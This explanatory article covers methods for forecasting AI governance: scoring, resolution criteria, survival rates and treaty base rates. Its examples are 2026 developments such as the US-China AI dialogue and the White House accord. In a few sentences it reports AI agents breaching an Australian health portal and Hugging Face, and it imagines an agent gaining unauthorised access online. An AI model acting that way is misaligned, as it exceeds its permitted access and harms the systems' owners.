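# Forecasting international AI governance with expert judgement and scenarios

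## What is being forecast, and by what methods

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, talks, standards and pledges that states and companies use to limit or oversee artificial intelligence. Forecasting it means estimating which of these arrangements governments and developers will make, what the arrangements will contain, and whether they will last. The methods come from the study of world politics, where researchers have spent decades collecting predictions about wars, elections and agreements and checking them against events.

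Early proposals for governing AI imagined one institution. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for very capable AI systems. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reported that this idea had faded within a year. It predicted instead a "regime complex" of many overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none in charge of the rest. Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe a few weeks of mid-2026 in which the G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives, the United Nations held its first AI dialogue for all 193 member states, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a Chinese-led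 World AI Cooperation Organization. "Will the world govern AI?" is therefore too coarse a question to forecast, and forecasters have to ask smaller questions about particular arrangements, which differ a good deal in how they come about and how they can fail.

### Whom an arrangement binds, and how

A binding law applies to everyone within one jurisdiction and carries penalties. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few of them (social scoring, for instance), puts strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, and allows fines for firms that break the rules. Laws of this kind are slow to pass or repeal, but legislators can postpone them. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU finalised a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which deferred the high-risk duties by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Someone who predicted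 in 2024 that the Act would still stand in late 2026 and that its main duties would all arrive on schedule would have been right only about the first.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The current example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that public bodies use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people the means to challenge decisions based on an AI system. They have some choice in how they apply these duties to private firms and may exempt activities that protect national security. The treaty does not cover defence.

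None of this is in operation yet. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must first ratify the treaty, including at least three Council of Europe members. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. For example, if the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. At least four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

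Signing a treaty is easier than ratifying it, which explains the gap between the two. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, points out that a government gains reputation from the signature alone, whereas ratification can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. A signature still has some legal weight, since a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The distinction matters for forecasts because "there will be a treaty" can mean that negotiators finish a text, that states sign it, that enough of them ratify it, or that it enters into force, and the probabilities of these events may differ widely.

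A state-to-state dialogue commits governments to little more than talking. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name reflects an executive order from the same month, which directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 11 November 2026) described a planned dialogue in Shenzhen at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

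Talks can also produce understandings that are hard to confirm. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Whether the two countries "reached an agreement" therefore depends on how much weight one gives to one side's oral account.

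A government can impose unilateral controls without another country's agreement. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the policy to chips that Chinese firms rent remotely. According to the BIS (2026) announcement, the aim is to close a route around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the same document rescinds the Biden administration's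 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. Because one government can quickly introduce or drop such a control, forecasting it largely means predicting what one administration will do.

A voluntary accord is a public promise without legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* stresses that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Forecasters will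 therefore find it much harder to tell whether the six companies keep their promises than whether a seventh company signs.

The last category is policy that a developer writes for itself. For example, the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sets out the safeguards the company plans to apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic can amend the policy at any time. It is also the main judge of its own compliance, a weakness that Business Standard describes in developers' safety testing generally.

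An arrangement's title is a poor guide to how to classify it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is an official act of government, but the scheme it sets up is voluntary. Developers who take part give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly disclaims any compulsory licensing. For forecasting purposes, it is more like the accord than the AI Act.

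### Will, could and should

Writing about the future of AI governance has three aims that are easy to confuse: predicting what will probably happen, describing what could happen so that people can prepare for it, and arguing for what should happen.

*The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck's report on an October 2025 conference of scholars and policymakers at the University of Pennsylvania, contains predictions, possibilities and advice, often on the same page. It predicts that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, "will likely emerge gradually". It raises the possibility, without giving a likelihood, that AI could put subtle strain on nuclear deterrence by adding speed and uncertainty to a crisis. It also advises that nuclear systems "must remain AI-free zones".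 A conference report can reasonably include all three, but they have to be judged differently, and a reader who wants to know how good the experts' foresight was can use only the predictions.

A prediction is wrong if events go the other way. A scenario describes what could happen, so even if it never comes true, it can be useful if it is coherent and led someone to prepare for something they had overlooked. Advice can be sound even if nobody will follow it. For example, a person can believe that the nuclear powers ought to ban AI from launch decisions by treaty and still put the chance of such a treaty by 2030 at 3%. It is a mistake to let the wish for a treaty raise the estimate, or to assume that a scenario is probable because it is detailed.

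### The methods

In an expert survey, researchers send a set of questions to people with relevant knowledge and report the median answer and the spread. Each respondent usually answers once and alone. Surveys are fairly quick and can cover events decades ahead, but respondents rarely face consequences for being wrong, and the result depends on whom the researchers ask and who replies.

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and scores their answers against the outcomes, so the organisers can compare participants' records. Participants can usually revise their forecasts as news comes in. The organisers can also combine the answers into a single forecast that gives more weight to people who have done well. Some tournaments have identified the generalists with the best records, known as superforecasters, and put later questions to them.

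Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts with money instead of scores. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%. This is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money until the contract pays out can push the price away from what traders believe.

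A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Its writers typically choose a few forces they think will matter, such as the pace of AI progress or US-China relations, and assume a direction for each. They then work out step by step what the main actors would do. They often present several scenarios together, usually without saying how likely each one is.

In a role-play game, people or computer models play the parts of governments and companies. They begin from a given situation and take turns making moves, and an umpire decides what follows from each move, so no single author plans the course of events. One play-through shows that the players could reach a given outcome, but not how often they would. Even many play-throughs show only how often those players reached it under those rules.

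Surveys, tournaments and markets produce probabilities and serve the first of the three aims. Scenarios and games mostly serve the second, though people also use them to argue for policies.

### From a statement to a score

The Carnegie Endowment paper of March 2024 forecasts that negotiating and ratifying international conventions "will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". Six months later the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature, and two years after that, one party had ratified it. The forecast looks shrewd on the whole, but nobody can settle whether it was right, because "many" has no number and "medium term" has no end date, so almost any course of events would have been compatible with it.

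A probability forecast avoids this by attaching a number from 0 to 100% to a stated event by a stated date. It also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules, fixed beforehand, for deciding whether the event has happened. These are harder to write than one might expect, as the chip rule shows. The official announcement is dated 15 November 2026. National Law Review dates the release to 16 November and expected the rule to take effect on publication on the 19th. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, a news agency report, says it took effect immediately. The question "will the United States have a remote-access rule in effect by 17 November?" would have resolved yes on Tang's account and no on National Law Review's. A careful question writer names the document that decides the answer, here presumably the published rule.

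Forecasters often start with the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 10 of 50 earlier conventions had entered into force within three years of opening for signature (invented figures), the base rate would be 20%. A forecaster might then adjust that figure up or down for whatever is special about the case at hand. Choosing the comparable cases, called the reference class, takes judgement. The Council of Europe's AI convention could be grouped with all Council of Europe treaties, with treaties that need only five ratifications, or with treaties about new technologies, and each class may give a different rate.

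Once the outcome is known, the usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$, $o_i$ is the outcome and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 20% to a treaty entering into force by the end of 2027. If no treaty does, the score on that question is $(0.2-0)^2 = 0.04$. If one does, it is $(0.2-1)^2 = 0.64$. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds the squared gap for the non-event as well, so studies that use it report figures twice as large.)

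Squaring the gap gives people a reason to be honest. If an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so reporting a number higher or lower than $q$ makes the expected score worse. The second term is due to luck, which no skill can remove. It is 0.16 for an event with a 20% chance. The second session of the UN dialogue is scheduled for New York in May 2027, and if its chance of going ahead on time is 97%, the term is only about 0.03. Everyone will look skilled on a question set full of such near-certainties, so Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

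The score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. For example, about a fifth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three people each answer the same 100 questions about proposed AI rules, and the event in question happens in 20 cases.

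| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% on every question | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% on 20 questions, of which 16 come true; 5% on the other 80, of which 4 come true | 0.07 |
| Clara | 90% on the same 20 questions as Ben; 40% on the other 80 | 0.17 |

Anna has perfect calibration and no discrimination. She knows only the base rate, so her forecasts don't help a government decide which rules to prepare for. Ben has both calibration and discrimination. Clara discriminates just as well as Ben, but her probabilities are far too high, so she scores slightly worse than Anna. Because a poor score can hide real knowledge, it helps to look at calibration and discrimination separately. Clara's fault is easier to correct than Anna's, since anyone who knows Clara's record can scale her probabilities down.

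### Why one outcome settles little

A forecaster who gives a treaty a 20% chance of entering into force is not proved wrong if it does. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they put at 20% will happen. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions. If one gives a treaty a 20% chance, the other gives it 5%, and the true chance is 20%, then four times out of five there is no treaty and the worse forecaster gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.04. The better forecaster gains only in the rarer cases where a treaty is agreed, scoring 0.64 against 0.90, so the advantage shows only over many questions. If both keep giving the same numbers on questions of the same kind, the worse forecaster is still ahead after ten questions in about 38% of cases, and after fifty in about 10%. It takes more than a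 hundred questions for the expected difference between their scores to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling skill from luck.

That calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI governance often are not. The remote-access rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, and within the week Bessent was describing their understanding on military AI. Forecasts of the rule, the dialogue and the understanding could all have been right or all wrong depending on how well a forecaster understood the administration's handling of China, so the three results provide less evidence than three independent tests would.

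## When an arrangement counts as holding

Suppose someone predicts that the US–China talks on AI announced in September 2026 will hold for five years. To score that prediction, a judge needs to know what counts as failure. One government could walk out, the talks could lapse because nobody schedules the next meeting, or they could continue for years while neither side tells the other anything useful. Forecasts about laws and company pledges have the same problem, usually because a word such as "hold" or "succeed" covers several events that can happen separately.

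### Five events behind one question

Signature is the point at which the parties publicly accept a text. The equivalent step is a legislature's vote for a law and publication for a company policy. Entry into force is when the obligations start to bind. For a treaty, the gap between the two can last years, as it has for the Council of Europe's AI convention. A voluntary accord has no such gap, because no parliament has to approve it. A law can also take effect in stages. The EU's AI Act formally entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans applied only from February 2025, and most of its high-risk duties were due in August 2026. Anyone asking whether the Act is "in force" therefore has to specify which part.

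Compliance means that the parties do what they agreed to do. A judge can establish it only if someone can watch them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the two armed forces were keeping the agreement or ignoring it.

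An arrangement survives if it still exists on a given date. Laws and treaties mostly end formally, through repeal or withdrawal, so the end date is easy to find. Dialogues tend to end without an announcement, so a forecasting question about one needs a rule such as "no session for 18 months counts as the end".

Effect on behaviour is the hardest of the five to establish, because it depends on what the parties would have done without the arrangement. US export controls allow Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but nothing more advanced. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders even for the H200, according to Reuters, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. If that is right, low sales of American chips to China are weak evidence of how much the controls restrain Chinese buyers. Parties can also comply with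 an arrangement without achieving its purpose. A human officer may approve every strike, as the Shenzhen understanding seems to require, and still defer to the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

These events do not always come in order. A company may already be doing what a pledge requires before it signs, and a law can survive for decades while nobody enforces it. The definition of holding therefore has to specify which of these events count. An arrangement holds over a period if it stays in force, its parties comply with it, and nobody removes its main duties. The last condition is needed because an arrangement can formally stay in force after those duties are gone. The definition leaves out the arrangement's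 effect, which is often what people care about most, because judges would have to decide what would have happened without the arrangement before they could score a forecast.

### The clairvoyance test

Question writers can check their wording by imagining a clairvoyant who sees every fact about the future but doesn't know what the writer meant. A question passes the clairvoyance test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. The test comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard of Stanford University used it to make people define the events they were uncertain about.

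The clairvoyant would need several things clarified before answering even a seemingly clear question such as "Will the United States and China hold their first AI dialogue by November 2026?"

Sources can disagree about which dialogue was the first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, published a few days later, describes the talks due in November as the inaugural ones and cites the US administration for the schedule. By China's count, the first dialogue had taken place before the White House announced the dialogue.

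The deadline is also unclear. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, the next exchange was to take place "by November", which could mean before the month began or before it ended. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives the agreed deadline as the fourth quarter, which would allow a meeting as late as 31 December.

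The clairvoyant would also need to know which dialogue the writer meant, since the two governments use different names for it. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Yeni Şafak quotes a spokesman for China's foreign ministry calling it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". If a question contains only the American name, a judge could refuse to count a meeting that Beijing announces under its own name.

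Finally, a definition of an AI dialogue has to specify who must take part. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi told Trump that the two sides should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Their meeting was a dialogue about AI in the ordinary sense, but probably not the kind most forecasters had in mind.

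This version, for example, comes much closer to passing: "Will US and Chinese officials meet between 1 October and 30 November 2026, Beijing time, in person or by video, for a session of the AI dialogue (under whatever name) that the two governments agreed to in September? A conversation between the presidents alone does not count. The answer is no unless both governments have publicly confirmed the session by 15 December." Without the last sentence, a judge who finds no news of a meeting can't tell whether to answer no or keep waiting.

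Rewording a forecasting question does not always make it resolvable. In a single interview, Bessent said that under the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first description would cover routine targeting by a drone, but the second might not. TechRadar notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Until they do, even someone who could watch every future operation would not know whether the parties had complied.

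A precise question can still be uninformative. "Will the words 'Super Intelligence Dialogue' appear on the White House website on 1 December?" passes the clairvoyance test, but the answer would not help a government judge whether it can rely on the talks. Question writers often have to choose between an event they can define and the event they care about. They can address this by asking both a loose question, which a minimal version of the event would satisfy, and a strict one, which requires the substance. The wording matters mainly when the two answers differ, as they do on near misses such as the US export-control directive of June 2026. A forecaster who has seen only one of the questions can then draw the wrong lesson.

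### Four arrangements under a loose and a strict criterion

The table applies this to four arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Loose question | Answer | Strict question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Does Anthropic still have the policy? | Yes | Does it still contain the pledge to pause? | No |
| EU AI Act | Is the Act in force? | Yes | Did its high-risk duties start on the original date? | No |
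| White House accord | Does the accord still stand? | Yes, barring a withdrawal | Have all six companies kept every promise? | Nobody can tell |
| US–China AI dialogue | Have officials held formal talks on AI since the summer? | Yes | Have both governments confirmed a session in October or November? | Not so far |

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, the company also publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports, so someone who mainly values openness could argue that the policy is stronger.

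Whether the policy held depends on whether the pause was one of its main duties, which it very probably was. Reports and roadmaps take some staff time, whereas a pause could lose a company its place in the market, and outsiders had most reason to want a promise about the step the company would find hardest to take. On that reading, the policy remained in place but did not hold. A forecaster writing a question in 2024 could have avoided this dispute by listing the main duties before anyone knew which of them Anthropic would drop.

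A developer that writes its own policy can also change a rule before the rule constrains it, which is a problem for questions about compliance. If Anthropic trains a model under version 3.0 in circumstances where an earlier version would have required a pause, it has not violated its policy. The question "Will Anthropic violate its policy?" would resolve no, but "Will Anthropic do something that its 2024 policy ruled out?" may resolve yes. Only a question tied to a particular version can account for such a change.

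The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. EU amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start, according to National Law Review. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

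Under the definition above, postponing the high-risk duties does not by itself stop the Act from holding. The duties are still in the text, with fixed dates, and firms that expect them to take effect have a reason to prepare. But a legislature that postpones a duty every time it falls due has in effect removed it, so a forecasting question that runs for several years needs a limit. For example, a main duty could count as removed once legislators have deferred it by more than two years in total. Under that limit, the first deferral of the high-risk duties would not count as removal, but a further one-year deferral would.

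Survival is a very weak test of the White House accord. A company that finds its promises inconvenient can quietly neglect them, which is easier than withdrawing publicly, so the accord could well last for years whether or not anyone complies with it. The stricter question of whether the companies are keeping their promises cannot be answered for now, because the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The six companies could each hire a different evaluator using a different method, and all six evaluators could report success.

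Forecasters can still ask about steps visible from outside, such as whether each company has publicly named its external auditor and whether it has said which board committee receives the reports. A no by the end of 2027 would be fairly good evidence that a company was not keeping its promise, and a yes would be weaker evidence that it was. December 2026 is too early for either question, because the companies signed on 29 September and an audit takes time to arrange and carry out.

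The US–China dialogue is the case in which the facts are still uncertain. udn reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through their regular trade consultations, but there seems to have been no later confirmation that it took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary from 24 November, says the next dialogue is due that month and does not count the Shenzhen summit, held five days earlier, as that dialogue. So a judge using the rewritten question above would have to answer no on 15 December unless both governments confirmed a session before then. A judge who accepted any formal talks between officials could have answered yes in September.

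The September agreement also included a channel for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but a strict question about it would fail because the agreement gave too little detail. The White House text gave no starting date, and InfoCom notes that it didn't specify which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed on which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

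Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese portal and damaged nothing, Washington's silence would break the arrangement under Triolo's version but not under Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its own AI companies to report incidents. A government can't pass on a warning about an incident it hasn't heard of, so forecasters can watch for whether these systems are set up.

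### The arithmetic of survival

Once a question says what counts as collapse, a forecaster can estimate how likely it is over several years. Let $h$ be the chance that an arrangement collapses during a year, given that it was still standing when the year began. If $h$ is the same every year, the arrangement lasts $T$ years with probability

$$S(T) = (1-h)^T$$

With $h = 15\%$, the arrangement has an 85% chance of surviving each year and a $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ chance of lasting five years. The cumulative risk, or the chance that it collapses within $T$ years, is $1-(1-h)^T$, which is 56% for five years. Adding up the yearly risks would give 75%, which is too high because an arrangement that collapses in the second year can't collapse again in the fourth.

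| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

Readers can also use the formula in reverse to check an existing forecast. An 80% chance that an arrangement lasts five years implies a yearly risk of only about 4.4% that it ends. That may be reasonable for a law that is hard to repeal, but it is a bold estimate for a dialogue that depends on two leaders getting along.

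A forecast for an arrangement that does not yet exist must also include the chance that governments make it. If that chance is 20%, and the arrangement would then have a 44% chance of lasting five years, the chance of both is $0.20 \times 0.44 \approx 9\%$. For the arrangement to hold, its parties must also comply with it. If they would do so in 60% of the cases in which it survives (an invented figure), the chance falls to about 5%. People who follow negotiations closely can easily forget survival and compliance, because the news is nearly all about whether there will be a deal.

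The 9% is the chance that governments make the arrangement and that it then lasts five full years. "Will the arrangement exist five years from now?" is a different question with a higher answer, since a deal struck in the fourth year has only a year to survive. Suppose the 20% is spread evenly, so that the arrangement has a 4% chance of starting at the end of each of the five years. Its chance of existing at the end of the fifth is then

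$$0.04 \times (0.85^4 + 0.85^3 + 0.85^2 + 0.85 + 1) \approx 15\%$$

Multiplying also requires the right $h$, which is the risk of collapse in the worlds where governments did make the arrangement. Those worlds may differ from the average. A binding US–China treaty on AI, for instance, would most likely come during unusually good relations or after a bad scare, and either might make it sturdier than present relations suggest. It might also be more fragile, if one leader pushed it through against opposition at home.

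The choice between a loose and a strict criterion also changes $h$. Anthropic's policy has not collapsed since 2023 by the loose criterion, but it collapsed in less than two and a half years by the strict one. A forecaster who applies a survival rate from past treaties to a new pledge needs to define collapse the same way for both.

### Why the yearly risk moves

A constant $h$ is a convenience. In practice the risk rises and falls, often at dates that forecasters can see coming, and the survival formula becomes a product of different yearly terms:

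$$S(T) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

Elections are the most obvious of these dates. The Republican Party suffered setbacks in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the changed politics in Washington, new chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the US–China détente. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's attitude at the Shenzhen summit showed no change in his basic approach to China. Both views may be correct. A midterm election leaves the president in office, so the risk to a dialogue that depends on two leaders should rise more in January 2029, when a new president takes over.

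An election can also end an arrangement by leading to a stronger one. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to rein in the leading AI developers and to pause advanced AI development, VOA reported. If a later Congress made outside audits compulsory, the White House accord might lapse because nobody needed it any more. A forecasting question on whether the accord survives would then resolve to no, just as it would if the companies had abandoned their promises. Question writers who want to distinguish these outcomes have to say beforehand how they will treat a replacement.

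A crisis can make an arrangement more or less likely to fail. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents give governments a reason to want a warning channel, but they also make it harder to use, because a government that reports an accident may have to reveal what its companies' systems can do. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tension is high but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

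A rival's progress matters too. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China trails the United States in AI but is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. Restraint is easier for a party with a comfortable lead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the decision to pause to the company's lead, so anyone estimating how likely Anthropic is to pause in 2028 must first forecast how far ahead of its competitors it will be.

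An arrangement can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The Chinese commerce ministry places the AI talks under the US-China trade consultations. Reuters reported that Trump and Xi would probably leave the future of the tariff truce for their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce broke down, the consultations could stop and the AI dialogue with them, even if both governments still thought it useful. There is also a little evidence of resilience. The US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the presidents still met three days later.

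Averaging a yearly risk that changes over time can make an arrangement seem more or less likely to survive than it is. Suppose the risk of collapse is 5% in each of four quiet years, then 55% in the year after an election. The average is 15%, but the chance of lasting all five years is $0.95^4 \times 0.45 \approx 37\%$, lower than the 44% that a steady 15% would give. If the question closes just before the dangerous year, the chance of survival is 81%, higher than the 52% that a steady 15% would give. A forecaster who knows when the dangerous year falls should therefore use the separate figures.

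Uncertainty about $h$ has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether a new dialogue is a sturdy one with a 5% yearly risk of collapse or a flimsy one with a 25% risk, and thinks both equally likely. The average risk is again 15%, but the chance of lasting five years is now the average of 77% and 24%, or about 51%. If the dialogue does last five years, the forecaster should raise the probability that it is sturdy from 50% to about 77%, and lower the risk for the sixth year from 15% to about 10%, even if the dialogue itself has grown no stronger. A new arrangement of unknown quality is most likely to collapse early, and a forecaster who applies its first-year risk to every later year will be too pessimistic about arrangements that survive.

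## Base rates from earlier treaties and pledges

The survival formula uses a yearly risk of collapse. For an arrangement that does not exist yet, the best evidence about that risk is how often similar arrangements have collapsed in the past. A forecaster can start from this base rate and adjust it using Bayes' rule.

Suppose that 8 of 10 comparable agreements lasted five years (an invented figure). A forecaster would start with an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that a new agreement will last as long. But the new agreement has no means of verification, and agreements that collapsed were three times as likely to lack one as agreements that lasted. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster divides the odds by three, giving 4 to 3, or 57%. In practice, hardly anyone has counted how often failed agreements lacked verification, so the factor of three is a judgement. Forecasters can also easily adjust twice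 for the same thing, such as by lowering the estimate for weak verification and again for mutual distrust, when the distrust is the reason verification is weak.

Base rates from small classes also need a correction. If all six members of a class lasted, a 100% estimate for the next one is too high. A common remedy, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so six out of six becomes seven out of eight, or 88%.

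### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tried to collect all the existing evidence. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and that they covered 53 treaties.

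Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The research found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Outside trade and finance, treaties tended to do better if they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators in large forums weaken the text to reach consensus.

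This is discouraging for AI governance. The White House accord, for example, relies on audits and reports and has no penalties. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, especially for security treaties, where nobody can observe the wars they may have prevented. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, in which case adding penalties to another treaty would achieve less than the comparison implies. Even the trade result is not fully settled, since economists have argued for two decades over how much World Trade Organization membership raises trade.

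Nor can these results supply a survival rate, because they measure a treaty's effect, which the definition of holding leaves out.

### Why governments rarely limit arms

Arms control is the obvious comparison for a limit on powerful AI, and governments have seldom agreed to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that inspections also reveal other military secrets, which the inspecting state might use.

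In their model, one state can secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can share that saving as a reward for compliance. The arming state will comply without inspections if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating. $S$ is the total saving from the deal, which is the most the other side can offer and then withdraw. The other side learns of the cheating if the secret effort succeeds, which has probability $\lambda$ in each period, or if the effort fails but is detected, which has probability $\tau$. The right side is what the state expects to gain. $G$ is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished, and $k$ is the cost of the attempt. The discount factor $\delta$ is slightly below 1 because rewards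 and punishments arrive one period later.

With invented values of $\delta=0.99$, $S=10$, $G=60$ and $k=1$, a state with a 10% chance of arming successfully in each period will comply if the chance of detection is at least 44%. If the state can arm faster in secret, with a 15% chance of success in each period, the chance of detection has to be at least 76%.

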